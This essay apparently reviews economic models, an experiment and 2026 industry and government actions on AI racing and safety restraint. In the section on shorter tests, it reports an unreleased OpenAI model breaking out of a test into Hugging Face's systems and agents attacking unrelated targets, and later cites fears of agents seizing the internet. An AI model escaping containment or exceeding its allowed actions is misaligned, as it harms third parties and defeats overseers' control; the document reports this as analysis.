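If α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Pacing means giving up half of top speed. If both companies pace, each loses 0.5 of profit growth, because its rival's slowdown partly offsets its own. If only one paces, it loses 1, because its rival doesn't slow down. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing together is worthwhile but pacing alone isn't. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples at this hazard, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing, so it races for a gain of less than 2%.

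Greater danger also leads to more restraint in the game behind the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), if players must commit to always being safe or always being unsafe. This game, too, has three zones, which depend on the maximum disaster risk from unsafe play. Below about 52%, only unsafe play is stable. Between about 52% and 92%, safe and unsafe play are both stable, and above about 92%, only safe play is. These percentages depend on the prizes in the game, so they can't be used to estimate how dangerous real AI would have to be for developers to show restraint.

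Fear does not always make developers slow down. If capabilities are already too far ahead of safety research, the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model keeps racing even when its rival would cooperate, because waiting for safety research to catch up would take too long and expose the leader to too much danger in the meantime. Companies that want to coordinate their pace therefore have a reason to start early.

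### Restraint that nobody can see

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that all his competitors would pause too. "I think so," he said. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

Fudenberg and Koh show how secrecy can undermine pacing. In the middle zone, pacing can rest on the threat that if either company speeds up, the other will race from then on. But if companies see each other's models only after release, a company that secretly speeds up goes unnoticed until its next release, and by then it has a lead that its rival can't take back. A longer delay in detection means a larger lead, and beyond a certain delay the threat no longer works. Evaluators who work inside the companies and report on unreleased models would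 shorten the delay.

Even perfect openness doesn't make pacing stable when the hazard is low, because developers gain more by racing, while pacing can survive any delay when the hazard is high. Openness therefore matters most for people who think AI is dangerous enough that everyone would want shared restraint, but not so dangerous that anyone would want to hold back alone.

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), assumes that a company that stops development can never restart, and that only further development is dangerous, not existing models. If each company sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If news travels slowly, though, a company that stops first falls behind, and the danger continues until its rival learns that it has stopped. Both companies may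 then race forever, which makes a disaster certain.

The outcome also depends on trust, because each company may suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops. When trust is low, every stable outcome ends in disaster. When it is moderate, the companies may stop at once or race to disaster. When it is high, two reasonable companies are very unlikely to race forever.

In the moderate case, a modest improvement in monitoring could make things worse. A company that expects to learn quickly when its rival stops has an incentive to keep going until then, since it loses little by waiting. If both companies think this way, neither stops first. A large improvement would help, because stopping first becomes safe again once news travels fast enough.

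### The prize and the risk that each lab ignores

In these models, companies go too fast because they want to win and because others would bear some of the harm they risk causing. The economist Li Gan tried to measure how much each reason contributes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan modelled three labs during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to use for making models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time.

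Suppose one of three competing labs is deciding whether to take one more month. The delay lowers its expected payoff by 0.25% because the reward comes later, and by another 2.5% because a rival becomes more likely to win the market, for a total of 2.75%. The delay also lowers the danger, but two thirds of that benefit goes to the other two labs. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if it reduces the total danger by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

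If a common rule instead slows all three labs equally, no lab's chance of winning changes, and together the labs take the whole danger into account. They accept the delay if it reduces the danger by as little as 0.25%.

Gan also removed one force at a time. Each cell of the table gives the reduction in danger that a lab requires before it accepts another month, the share of compute it uses for capability research, and the resulting chance of catastrophe.

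| | Speed helps a lab win | Speed doesn't affect who wins |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab counts a third of the danger it adds | 8.3%; 50% of compute; 75% chance | 0.75%; 0.33% of compute; 12% chance |
| Each lab counts all of the danger it adds | 2.75%; 3.1% of compute; 33% chance | 0.25%; 0.06% of compute; 6% chance |

The takeoff lasts 18 months when the labs race and 69 months under the common rule. Removing the contest for the prize first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total improvement. If labs already count all the danger, removing the contest lowers the chance from 33% to 6%, which is 39% of the total. The average of the two shares is 65%. The shares differ because the contest and the labs' failure to count all the danger multiply each other's effects, so whether the prize causes most of the racing depends on which is removed first.

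The 75% chance of catastrophe is an input to the model. Gan took it, along with the 18 months, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and adjusted the strength of the contest until racing labs spent half their compute on capability research. The 25% chance in Gan's milder version is also an input, and comes from a group of forecasters. From these inputs, the model calculates how much would change under other rules. In the milder version, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to about 4%, and the contest accounts for 44% of the improvement on average.

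Surveys of AI researchers give typical estimates of only 5% to 10%. If the input is below about 12%, the model can't reproduce labs that spend half their compute on research, because impatience and the danger each lab ignores would together push them past half, even with no prize to win. Gan argues that the input should be higher than the surveys suggest, since the model covers only worlds with a fast takeoff. That is reasonable, but it also means the headline results don't apply to worlds where AI improves gradually.

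The figure of 69 months needs similar caution. Labs that spend 0.06% of their compute on capability research have practically stopped doing it, but they still finish within six years because total compute in the model doubles every six months whatever they do. The model also assumes that all the danger ends when the takeoff does.

The model is more useful for comparing policies. If one lab slows to the level of the common rule, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it applied to every lab. The risk also rises with the number of labs. Two racing labs take nearly 28 months and have a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four take under 15 months and have an 81% chance.

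Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord asks for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. If it persuaded every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, racing labs would feel safer and raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also set their speed. Audits would still be worth having, but labs would lose part of the added safety by going faster.

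### Why the models disagree

Some of the models imply that secrecy is better and others that openness is, mainly because they differ on whether rivals can respond to each other. Teams in the Oxford model choose once, so they can use information only to decide how hard to compete. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep watching each other and adjusting, so they can also use information to reward restraint and punish cheating. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is closer to real competition between states, which goes on for years.

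The effect of information about a rival also depends on what it reveals. A developer may panic if it learns that a rival is just one step behind, but news that the rival has slowed down may allow both to relax. An ideal monitoring system would therefore report a rival's speed but not its position. In practice, testing an unreleased model is likely to reveal both, so openness could frighten rivals at first and reassure them only later.

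Publishing research results is another kind of openness, and the models differ on its effects too. In the Oxford model, a leader that shares what it knows shrinks its own lead, which leaves less room for safety, and none if the lead falls to zero. But Gan found that if every lab publishes everything immediately, labs slow to the pace of the common rule, because nobody can get ahead by rushing. In the Oxford model, two equally capable teams can still compete by cutting corners.

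In practice, companies are only partly open. They release some models, often late, and keep much of their research private. These releases help followers catch up without ending the contest, which is closer to the situation the Oxford researchers worried about. Gan's result also leaves out foreign rivals, so it can't settle whether American labs should publish work that Chinese labs would use.

Sharing could work better as part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which a follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The name refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which supports a similar exchange for nuclear power. Under such a pact, the leader could share medical AI, for example, while both countries held back from developing systems that improve themselves.

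The models also differ on how safety research affects racing. In Gan's model, better safety research makes racing less dangerous, so labs speed up, which cancels about a quarter to a third of the benefit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes pacing more attractive, because companies give up less speed by keeping level with it. Safety research may therefore restrain a race if companies go only as far as it allows, but encourage racing if they rely on it for protection.

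The largest disagreement is over how bad losing control of AI would be compared with losing to a rival. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the contest between states as a prisoner's dilemma. It assumes that governments care more about relative power than about safety, because defeat by a rival is an immediate threat and loss of control is a distant one. Under that assumption, any country that pauses loses, so racing follows almost automatically. Roussel and colleagues allow for governments that fear loss of control more than defeat, and find that racing is then not inevitable.

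Most of these models assume that both sides agree on how great the danger is, which may be their least realistic feature. If two countries are level and one thinks the danger is small, that country will race. By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the other will then pause only if it puts *C* above 8.9, whereas 1.6 would be enough if its rival were equally worried. A careful government facing an unworried one may therefore do more good by changing its rival's mind about the danger than by setting an example.

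## Whether racing has weakened safety in practice

Mathematical models can explain why close rivals would cut corners, but they can't show that anyone does. Researchers have tested the idea by having people play a small race for money. The actions of companies and governments are better evidence but harder to interpret, because they usually face several pressures at once.

### A race played for money

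In July 2026 Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each person ran an imaginary company and raced against one other player. Each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, which gives an expected length of nine rounds.

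Players earned a little money in each round:

| Your payoff | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **You play Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **You play Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Whoever had taken the most steps at the end won another 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk. Losers faced no risk of a setback.

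Even at a 90% risk, you do better by always playing Unsafe than by always playing Safe if your rival plays Unsafe in all nine rounds. If you always play Safe, you get 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 and no prize. If you always play Unsafe, you tie and get 9 × 2 + 50 = 68, which the 90% risk reduces to 6.8 on average. Two players who both always play Safe get 59 each, so at 90% the game is a stag hunt.

After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting data that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they did not. A player's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, also did not predict how often that player chose Unsafe. The other findings come from exploring the data afterwards, so they are more likely to be flukes.

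The clearest of these findings is that players copied each other. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were about level with their rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) in one version of the full analysis and not significant (*p* = 0.11) in another, which left out the player's first choice. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect was reversed. Players who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again, possibly because Unsafe choices had put them ahead in the first place. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that people take risks in response to others' risk-taking,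 but poor evidence that falling behind makes them reckless.

### Language models in the same race

A month later, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in the same game. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

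OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people, at 54%, but players with similar averages can play very differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the people, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fit one of two. Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, so it responded to risk much more strongly than people did.

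In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was in the lead, which is consistent with the effect of falling behind. But when a prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the order reversed, with 50% for last place and 63% for the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect the same statistical problem as in the human data, since a model that often plays Unsafe is more likely to be in the lead.

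Changing the executive described in the prompt from very cautious to very bold raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a government used such models to simulate a rival, the results would mostly reflect the character it had written into the prompt.

It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this only for a small Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-7B, which wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time.

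Even the human results are weak evidence of what governments will do. The players were strangers competing for a few pounds, and they couldn't talk, sign an agreement or consult an adviser. More importantly, only a winner could suffer a setback, whereas a country that lost control of an AI system would also endanger its rival. This shared danger might make governments more careful than the players, because the loser of the race could also be harmed, or less careful, because others would bear part of the harm.

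The experiment suggests looking outside the laboratory for organisations that relax a safety rule because a rival has none.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include provisions about rival developers in theirs.

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would do so only if it first confirmed that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, judged that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions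 of dollars in economic damage. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

The last condition keeps two companies that both have this clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, because each must stay more protective than the other. But it doesn't help much against a third company with no safeguards. Almost any safeguards are more protective than none, so the least careful developer could lower the standard for everyone else.

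Google DeepMind's clause is vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that some precautions do society little good unless the whole field adopts them, and that whether it adopts them may depend on what others do. There is no public sign that either company has used its clause. That is more reassuring in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI promised to announce it if it did and Google DeepMind made no such promise.

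Anthropic has gone further and rewritten its main promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company replaced this with version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026), which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the policy's most significant update yet. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

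Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* took effect in July 2026 and was still the latest version the company listed on 2 December. In it, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because if careful developers paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

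Rivals matter to the new policy in three ways:

- **When Anthropic is clearly ahead.** This applies if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **When rivals are careful.** If Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are following its industry recommendations, it aims to follow them too.
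- **When everyone is taking risks.** Anthropic may decide that AI poses a high risk across the industry but go ahead partly because its own models add little to it. It must then publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', and explain the benefits of continuing. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve.

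The first rule follows the logic of the models in the previous section, in which a lead leaves room for safety. But it also means that Anthropic's promise to delay does not apply in a close race, where the models predict the most danger, although the company says it would still strongly consider pausing.

Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". So it loosened its written safety commitment because of what rivals might do. This is the best-documented case of competition weakening such a commitment.

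It doesn't prove that any particular model became less safe. Anthropic now also has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. These reports give outsiders more to examine, but having to explain a risky decision doesn't prevent a company from making it.

Commercial rivalry explains these clauses better than rivalry between states does. OpenAI and Anthropic write about other developers without distinguishing Chinese from American ones, and their closest competitors are American. Where Anthropic does mention foreign governments in its policy, it cites them as a reason for stricter precautions. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends security strong enough to prevent theft by even the most capable states.

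### Shorter tests and longer pauses

There is some evidence of rushed safety testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety tests from months to days, as it hurried to keep its edge over competitors. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Both accounts could be true, but automation wouldn't help much with dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

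In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Competition may have left people less time to think about the risks, but a company without rivals could also have made the misjudgment Pachocki describes.

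The evidence about OpenAI's safety staff is harder to use because accounts conflict. The Financial Times reported that in July the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI responded to the break-in by slowing down. It paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, and put its largest training run on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, also cites early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have reached its "Critical" level for hacking.

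It also made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for training its most capable models. Automated classifiers examine a model's internal activity at every token and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. This takes about 20% more compute, so a training run that would have taken six weeks now takes a little over seven on the same chips.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI had found that Astra, with the right tools, could discover unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company therefore required stronger safeguards, although its competitor clause might have tempted it to look for a reason to weaken them.

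Anthropic also slowed down, saying on 30 November that it would delay its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes this as a pause in general releases, but a company can still train its next model during such a pause.

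These decisions count against the idea that competition leaves companies no choice, because each company gave up time while its rivals could keep working. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI said that its pause set it back against competitors and that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground.

But the pauses lasted weeks, and both were at least partly about hacking. A company whose model breaks into someone else's computers can expect lawsuits, angry customers and new laws, so it has selfish reasons to be careful. It has less to gain from guarding against a disaster that would fall on everyone. The cases also don't show what either company would do if a pause meant losing its lead. Anthropic's chief writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or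 required)" to hold a model back, and requiring it is up to governments.

### Rules that governments dropped or postponed

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training plans and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a new order that made it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's dominance in AI. It told officials to suspend, revise or rescind measures taken under Biden's order that conflicted with that policy.

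Trump defended repealing Biden's AI order as a way to keep America ahead, but the 2024 Republican platform had already promised the repeal, claiming that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. A Republican president would probably have cancelled it even if China had no AI industry. Rivalry with China made the repeal easier to defend and may have made it broader.

Government testers still examine frontier models despite the repeal, but American companies now take part voluntarily. The government lost a legal power to demand information, which matters most when a company has something to hide.

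Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws is a stronger case. In it he argued that the United States was in a race with adversaries for supremacy, and that its companies had to be free of burdensome regulation to win. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. American AI companies also had commercial reasons to want fewer state rules, and had lobbied for a single, lighter national standard. But here the foreign race was part of the official reason for removing rules, some of which concerned safety.

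This argument doesn't always prevent regulation. California passed its Transparency in Frontier AI Act in September 2025, despite years of warnings that such laws would help China. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May of the following year explaining how it complies with that act and with the European Union's code of practice. A company can't exempt itself from a law because a rival looks dangerous, the way it can loosen a voluntary policy.

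The European Union is often cited as another government that gave way to competitive pressure. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The duties would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The Commission wanted to make European industry more competitive, and large European companies had asked for a delay.

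The Commission also had a practical reason: the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. Europe does fear falling behind the United States and China, but mostly because it could lose markets and investment. The proposal left in place the duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The proposal is therefore evidence that economic rivalry can delay consumer and employment protections, but it provides very little evidence about loss of control.

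States may weaken safety more indirectly than directly. Anthropic cited the lack of effective regulation as one reason for dropping its pledge, and American leaders have cited China as a reason not to regulate. If both explanations are sincere, fear of China helped lead Anthropic to drop the pledge, even though no Chinese company had overtaken Anthropic.

It is hard to tell how much competition with China has weakened federal rules, because lobbying and a general dislike of regulation might have kept them weak anyway. A fair test would be whether American politicians who oppose AI rules on competitive grounds would accept them if China adopted equally strict ones, but they have not yet faced that choice.

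### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, two leading American developers became more open to scrutiny. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. It can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports themselves. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

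OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements to embed four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This goes beyond what Anthropic had promised. Its July policy requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Evaluators who work inside a company can also notice problems between reports, including in unreleased models. In the theory of the previous section, such access shortens the time a developer has to speed up secretly.

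The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power, though. An examiner works for a regulator that can fine or close a bank. METR can publish what it finds, but it can't stop a training run, and it works inside Anthropic by invitation. Amodei wants to change this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists embedded evaluators with employee-like access among the principles Amodei proposes for legislation.

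Rivalry between states doesn't obviously explain why the companies let evaluators in. The summer's incidents had given both companies a reason to reassure the public, and in late September they had signed a White House accord that asks for audits. Commercial rivalry may also have helped, since a company that refuses inspection looks worse once its main competitor has accepted it. OpenAI announced its agreements about a month after Anthropic. This would fit the copying that Domingos and Han saw in their players, though here it would be in the safer direction. But both companies were under the same outside pressure, so the order of the announcements can't show that one caused the other.

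## Whether a leading country can afford to slow down alone

OpenAI and Anthropic each gave up a few weeks in 2026 to make their models safer. Slowing a whole country's AI industry for a year or two would be a much larger sacrifice. If its rival keeps going at full speed, the country's lead shrinks by the length of the delay.

### A slowdown as long as the lead

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that American companies should slow down, and he gave two reasons for doing so now. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

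Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could learn little about these dangers by studying them. Researchers can learn a great deal more from today's models. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance. Companies would keep training models throughout.

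*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. With a lead of seven months, American companies could take seven extra months in total. Most estimates put the lead at four to nine months, which is too short for the year or two that Amodei wants.

Amodei proposed to make up the difference by slowing China down. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He expected these measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years, when he thinks AI will matter most to the balance of power.

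In his November follow-up, Amodei called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed legal limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Anthropic's training delay, described in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, doesn't reduce the United States' lead if another American company is equally advanced, so it doesn't show that the whole country could slow down and keep its lead.

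### Beijing's objection

Many Chinese critics see the plan as an attempt to contain China, presented as a safety measure. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, found it contradictory because Amodei says a worldwide slowdown needs China's cooperation but also asks Washington to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University saw a commercial motive, since Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said an AI company gains political importance and a higher valuation when people believe its technology will decide the fate of nations. All three spoke to the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, for *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The newspaper probably did not look for anyone who agreed with Amodei.

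Amodei answered a similar question in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology. He said that supporting export controls and worrying about a race "aren't really opposed", and that he worried about a race between equally matched countries. This fits the Oxford model described earlier, in which a leader with a close rival has less room for safety precautions.

His answer explains why someone who cares about safety might want the controls, but it doesn't refute the charge of containment. In November he still wanted to keep the controls while seeking an agreement, so an agreement would require China to slow down and accept second place. China's main benefit would be a lower risk of an American accident, which matters to Beijing only if it takes that risk seriously.

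A plan for an American lead can also make Chinese developers work harder. In September a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote in a popular blog post that other companies would carry on if one person stopped, which left "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". According to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), Liu especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. This is much like Amodei's reason for racing, except that Amodei doesn't want the Communist Party to control it. One blog post doesn't show what Chinese developers think in general.

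### How long a halted leader stays ahead

If a leader stops completely, a follower that is six months behind might need more than six months to catch up, because it can no longer learn from the leader's new advances. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, divides the follower's progress into two parts:

*follower's monthly progress = its own research + a fixed fraction of the gap*

If *F* is the leader's capability and *F*ᴮ the follower's, this becomes

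d*F*ᴮ/d*t* = *a* + δ(*F* − *F*ᴮ)

Here *a* is the speed of the follower's own research. The second term is diffusion, the spread of methods and know-how from the leader. It closes a fraction δ of the gap each month and stops if the follower gets ahead. In Gan's full model, *a* rises as the follower gets more compute and better models, but the effect of a halt is easier to see if *a* is constant.

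Suppose the follower is 100 points behind on some scale of capability. Its own research adds 3.4 points a month, and diffusion closes 13.3% of the remaining gap each month. It therefore starts by gaining 16.7 points a month. At that speed, it would gain 100 points in six months. The table shows what happens if the leader halts.

| Months after the halt | Gap | Monthly progress from own research | Monthly progress from diffusion |
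|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

The follower slows down as it gets closer, because there is less left to copy. With a starting gap *G*, it catches up after ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ months. Here δ*G*/*a* is 3.9, so the formula gives ln(4.9)/0.133, or 12 months.

Gan took both the 12 months and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project as assumptions. Gan then calculated from them that about 80% of the follower's progress must come from the leader. If a four-month lead also yielded 12 months, the share would have to be 94%, and with an eight-month lead it would be 58%.

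Nobody has measured how much of China's progress in AI comes from distilling American models. If American officials are right that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have kept up, the United States can slow down for longer without losing its lead. If Chinese companies advance mostly through their own work, it has less time. Gan shows how much less by comparing followers that are all six months behind but differ in where their progress comes from.

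| Share of follower's initial progress from diffusion | Speed of its own research compared with the leader's | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 |
| None | 1.00 (equal compute) | 4.4 |

The last two rows differ because compute keeps growing. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. Six months ago, the leader therefore had half its present compute and did research at 71% of its present speed. A follower that repeats the leader's work at the leader's original pace needs six months. A follower that has as much compute as the leader has today needs 4.4 months for the same work.

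A leader that slows down without stopping stays ahead if it moves at least as fast as the follower can through its own research alone. In the 100-point example, if the leader halves its speed to 8.3 points a month, its lead shrinks towards 37 points and then holds steady. If it then stopped completely, the follower would catch up in less than seven months, compared with 12 if the leader had stopped at the start. A steady slowdown therefore leaves the leader less time to deal with an emergency later.

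A leader that falls behind may still win the race. In Gan's main scenario, a leader that halts for three years loses first place after one year, but is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Once the follower is in front, it has nobody to copy, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same level. Whether the leader can accept two years in second place depends on what the follower could do with a temporary advantage. For example, the follower could find and exploit software flaws before the leader fixed them.

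### Compute as a reserve

A country with far more chips might not need a long lead in models, because compute matters so much to catch-up time. Parrack (2026) argues this in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good.

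On these figures, the United States could use its lead of a few months to work on safety and then match China's research speed with a fraction of its own compute. It could use the rest to improve security and run more AI systems. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China and use some of them to defend against Chinese cyberattacks.

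Parrack adds that slowing down may lose little time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a company that works more steadily might avoid some of those setbacks. The argument is plausible for accidents that stop a company's own work, but not for dangers that never slow it down.

The argument is good evidence that the United States could recover from a short slowdown. It is weaker because the country's nine-to-one advantage is divided among companies that compete with each other. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute in one project while the United States couldn't. The advantage also depends on export controls, which President Trump has loosened and tightened within a year.

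### Safety rules that help at home and hurt abroad

A rule that makes American AI safer can make the world less safe if China keeps racing. Gan's earlier paper found that if American labs were the only ones that mattered, they should together use 0.06% of their compute for capability research. Under that limit, a foreign rival racing at full speed would overtake them after about 13.6 months.

Gan compares several rules in a scenario where the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. As in the earlier paper, this high starting figure is an assumption.

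| What the leader does while its rival races | Worldwide chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Races too | 80% |
| Slows whenever the monthly danger from its own AI reaches a ceiling | 97% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% |
| Uses 2.5% of compute for capability research throughout | 57% |
| Uses 5% for capability research and 25% for safety throughout | 41% |
| Pauses for 12 months at the start and works on safety | 29% |

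The danger ceiling and the older-models rule reduce the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65% and 68%, respectively. But they slow the leader mostly near the end, when its models are most powerful. A follower without such rules can catch up, so that two countries have extremely dangerous AI at the same time. In this scenario, the follower also learns about safety only half as fast.

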